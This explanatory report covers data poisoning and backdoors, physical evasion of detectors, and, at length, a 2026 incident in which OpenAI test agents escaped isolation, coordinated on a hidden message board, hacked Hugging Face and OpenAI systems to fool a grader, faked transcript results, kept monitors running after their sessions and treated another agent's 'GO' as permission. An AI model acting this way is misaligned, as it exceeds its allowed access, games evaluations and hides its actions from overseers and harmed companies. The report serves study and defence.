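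Another possible case is Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites that published millions of articles in 2024 although few people read them. Some researchers suspect that its operators write for AI crawlers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found in 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of its tests. A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review put the share at about 5%, mostly on questions where the chatbots could find few better sources. Chatbots that search the web may have read the articles while answering, which would not require poisoned training data.

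For criminals, the slow and uncertain reward probably explains the gap better than cost does. The spammers could benefit as soon as Gmail's filter changed. Someone who plants 250 documents on the web may wait months for a developer to collect them, without knowing whether they passed the developer's checks, and then has to find a way to make money from the result.

Poor detection is a stronger explanation for the small number of known attacks by states than by other attackers, because states can wait longer. A backdoor does nothing until someone enters its trigger phrase, so a developer could test a poisoned model thoroughly and find nothing wrong. There is no good evidence that states have planted such backdoors, but there would probably be very little even if they had.

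### Printed patterns and cardboard boxes

Evasion is harder in the physical world than on a screen. In 2020 Kaidi Xu and other researchers designed a T-shirt with a calculated pattern to stop an object detector, of the kind a security camera might use, from recognising its wearer as a person. The pattern allowed for the way cloth wrinkles as somebody walks. It worked 74% of the time in digital images and 57% of the time on real people. An earlier method, designed for flat surfaces, worked only 18% of the time.

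The shirt worked well, but the researchers knew which detector they had to fool and could study its inner workings. An intruder at a military base would usually not know which detector the base used or what other sensors it had.

Commercial products can also behave differently from laboratory models. In 2025 Ningfei Wang and colleagues tried published attacks on the traffic-sign recognition in commercially sold cars. Some attacks worked every time on a particular car's system, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research suggested. Many of the cars stored a sign after first recognising it, so hiding the sign briefly had little effect.

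A less formal military test shows why an attacker might not bother with calculated patterns. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, recounts how engineers in a DARPA project spent six days training a detector to recognise Marines walking around, then challenged eight Marines to reach it unnoticed. All eight succeeded without knowing how the detector worked. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. This is an anecdote rather than a controlled experiment, and better training might have enabled the detector to spot the Marines under the box.

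The best recent field evidence of evasion is the phishing email padded with innocent text, a crude method. For criminals, easier methods explain most of the gap between the calculated attacks in research and the attacks investigators find. The same is probably true of armies, which already have paint, nets and decoys. But secrecy explains more of the gap for armies than for criminals, because an army would keep a pattern that reliably fooled an AI system secret until a war. DARPA's SABER programme may reveal how well such patterns work against the Pentagon's own vehicles, but not whether another army has them ready.

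## AI agents as attackers: reconstructions from their logs

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack practice targets when about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Criminals had directed agents to attack AI suppliers before, but nobody ordered this attack. The record is unusually full because OpenAI's systems saved both the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote along the way.

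### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret string. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give access to the string. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, so the trouble came largely from agents that couldn't solve their tasks.

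OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. Some found they could leave notes in a shared software store. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the store this way and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale to the public.

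The agents got onto the internet, took over a workspace rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and found Hugging Face passwords left exposed online. On 11 July they exploited flaws that Hugging Face didn't know about. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and gained administrator-level control of several groups of machines. They also took credentials for its databases, code and messaging system. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found they had accessed five customer datasets, but no other models, datasets or applications that its customers use.

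Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network. By 19 July they had full administrator access to a group of research computers, and OpenAI's security staff finally noticed. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data, but its statement doesn't cover Hugging Face's customers.

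Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained the flag, so any of them could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check this, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it.

### What METR had to work with

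Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had the message board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the agents' reasoning. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

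Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, a person reading full time would need about 65 years to read them all. The investigators therefore used AI agents for most of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one. METR didn't catch the model lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

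The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence by inserting faked results into at least 7% of the transcripts while looking for ways to deceive the grader. Every fake that METR found was a small, obvious test, and a more convincing one would have been much harder to find.

OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions in advance, could remove confidential information, and limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits keeping in mind, while drafting, that a report could discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. One reader, commenting on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, wanted investigators to have the kind of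 access that American air crash investigators have, by law if necessary, which would remove the pressure METR describes.

### What the agents were looking for

To find out why agents joined the attack, METR examined the 100 that joined in the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. Its AI analysts labelled every reason that appeared in each agent's written reasoning.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
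|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The numbers add up to 367, or nearly four reasons per agent, so learning about the grader was not necessarily the main reason the 97% attacked Hugging Face. When the analysts picked one main reason for each agent, they chose learning about the grader for about 60 agents, and solutions or earlier records for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these labels in detail.

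Hugging Face described the intrusion more simply, as an attempt to get answers to a test. OpenAI also called looking up solutions a main motive, but added that many agents kept going because of what they believed about the grader. These accounts are mostly compatible, because an agent that wanted records of earlier attempts could have been looking for the answer or for clues about which answers had passed.

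A bigger difficulty is that a model's written reasoning may not show why it acted. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models test questions with hints to the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. A model can therefore act on something it never writes down, so a label such as "wanted information about the grader" may leave out the real cause.

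In this case, though, the agents' actions match what they wrote. They already had the flags, so looking for answers can't explain the days of further work. Some of them set up programs to monitor the grader and report to the message board after their own runs had ended, which would be strange to build for any other purpose. They also made little effort to disguise their reasoning, although they tried hard to disguise their actions. METR's finding is therefore fairly reliable as a description of what the group was working on, but much less reliable as an account of any particular agent.

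METR's investigation didn't cover why the agents were willing to go so far. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe the test's systems had become more common as training went on. The training had also rewarded such behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to examine such causes too, and to check whether a developer's planned fixes would address them.

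### Whether an agent can have a motive

Investigators infer a human attacker's motive from what the attacker took and what they did with it, and METR used much the same method. But the word "motive" carries assumptions about people that may not apply to AI agents.

In a modest sense, an attacker's motive can be the aim that best predicts what the attacker would do if circumstances changed. If somebody had told the agents on 10 July that the grader checked only the flag, most would probably have submitted their flags and stopped. A criminal who wanted to sell Hugging Face's data would have carried on. The agents therefore did have a motive in this sense, but one that a human intruder is unlikely to share.

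Investigators could test this by running the same model again with one fact changed, which they can't do with a human attacker. METR couldn't run this test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack.

Many agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for others, so "motive" is misleading if it implies that the attacker expects to benefit. One agent with a large budget left agreed to end its run early after other agents urged it to "sacrifice" itself for an experiment. It had already written in its reasoning that its own chances were near zero, which makes the choice look less generous, but it still gained nothing. OpenAI thinks the agents' unauthorised communication came from training that taught models to work in teams. Their readiness to help each other may have come from the same training.

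Some agents formed their purpose during the task, although the word "attacker" can also suggest a purpose settled beforehand. OpenAI describes an agent that wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as permission, although neither agent had the authority to give it.

Agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, so ignorance doesn't explain the attack. One agent decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to send a dataset's owner a polite email asking for access, which it considered social engineering (manipulating a person to get in), though it apparently objected less to breaking into the company that stored the dataset. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered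 alerting a human, but none that did.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company examined four cases. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package in a public software repository, where strangers could have installed it.

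Although Anthropic had made a mistake of its own, it still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what their developers intend. It found that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

These models had a better excuse than OpenAI's agents. They had been told that their targets were not real, and were reckless to ignore hints that they were. OpenAI's agents did something worse, because they had instructions to attack only the practice software, and many recorded in their reasoning that Hugging Face was a real company. But Anthropic was judging its own products, with no equivalent of METR's visit to OpenAI, and the finding about concealment depends partly on the same kind of written reasoning.

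Meta and Google have also confirmed incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. These confirmations show that the problem isn't limited to one developer's models. The causes are much less clear, because neither company's case has had an investigation as detailed as METR's.

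All these incidents took place in tests that asked models to hack, often without the safeguards that customers get, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary AI office assistant would break into something. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym again with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, its models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold.

### Who is responsible

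Early headlines focused on the model, as in Fatimah's (2026) *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, which reported OpenAI's disclosure for the German broadcaster DW on 22 July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejects that description. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed on 16 November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and argues that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and misled the public about its precautions.

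The state says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had disclosed only 27 of these incidents publicly. California is suing under its laws on unfair business practices and public nuisances. It wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and hand over any profits from them, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would come to

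80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

A court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled. Still, the orders probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. His complaint about fairness is reasonable, given the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, but it is a weak defence against the charge that the danger was foreseeable, because a danger that every laboratory knows about is easier to foresee.

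OpenAI's own account helps the state in other ways. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared software store. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which wiped the messages, and restarted the tests within days without understanding what the agents had been doing. It also says the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had a similar system in July but wasn't using it on these tests.

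So OpenAI could have foreseen that agents would escape again. It is less clear that it could have foreseen 700 of them attacking another company. No court has yet tested the state's claims, and the two sides differ on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, days after the attack. In its August account, OpenAI says that its own alert on 19 July led it to the connection, and that it then notified Hugging Face.

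Responsibility is fairly simple to assign here because OpenAI both developed the models and ran the test. ExploitGym accidentally included impossible tasks, and people had left passwords exposed, but neither mistake would have hurt Hugging Face if OpenAI had contained its agents. Responsibility will be harder to assign when an outside party runs the test. British government testers reported one such incident, separate from Anthropic's four, in which the developer could blame the test's set-up while the tester blamed the model's training.

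A model can't pay damages or fear prison, so in the threat models' formula the expected penalty for an agent is zero, and its developer pays for the attempt. Lawsuits like California's can penalise the developer, the only party likely to respond to a penalty. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a coalition of 15 states seeking answers from the company.

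### What the incident adds to the list of attackers

Organisations usually identify likely attackers by asking who would want something they have. Hugging Face might have listed thieves, spies and rivals on that basis, but it had little reason to list an American AI company that wanted nothing from it. It also had little reason to expect intruders to look for clues about a grader that didn't exist.

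AI companies and their suppliers are at higher risk from such agents because they store test data, models and records of other agents' work. But Modal's customer was attacked largely because its workspace was a convenient place to work from. The state also says in its complaint that OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks by OpenAI's agents on code databases, public information websites and foreign governments' databases of health information. A ministry could therefore be a target even if it holds nothing related to AI.

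OpenAI was a victim as well as the source, which points to a risk for any organisation that runs its own agents. An agent with company credentials is in a similar position to an insider such as Linwei Ding, who took Google's files while planning a business, but an agent may misuse its access simply because it can't finish a task by permitted means. If the aircraft parts maker told an agent to reconcile its stock records and forgot to give it access to one database, the agent might look for somebody's password. OpenAI is now training its models to stop and ask when a task is broken. Boone notes that OpenAI also reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, so a company can't rely on an agent's own logs alone.

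Victims will often struggle to recognise this kind of attacker. Hugging Face shut out the last agents a week before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Hundreds of coordinated intruders with stolen passwords would have looked like a criminal gang. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked for details of the hack that others in the industry could study, and for $100 million of computing power to build defences. Without such details, the next victim might spend weeks investigating the attack as data theft for profit.
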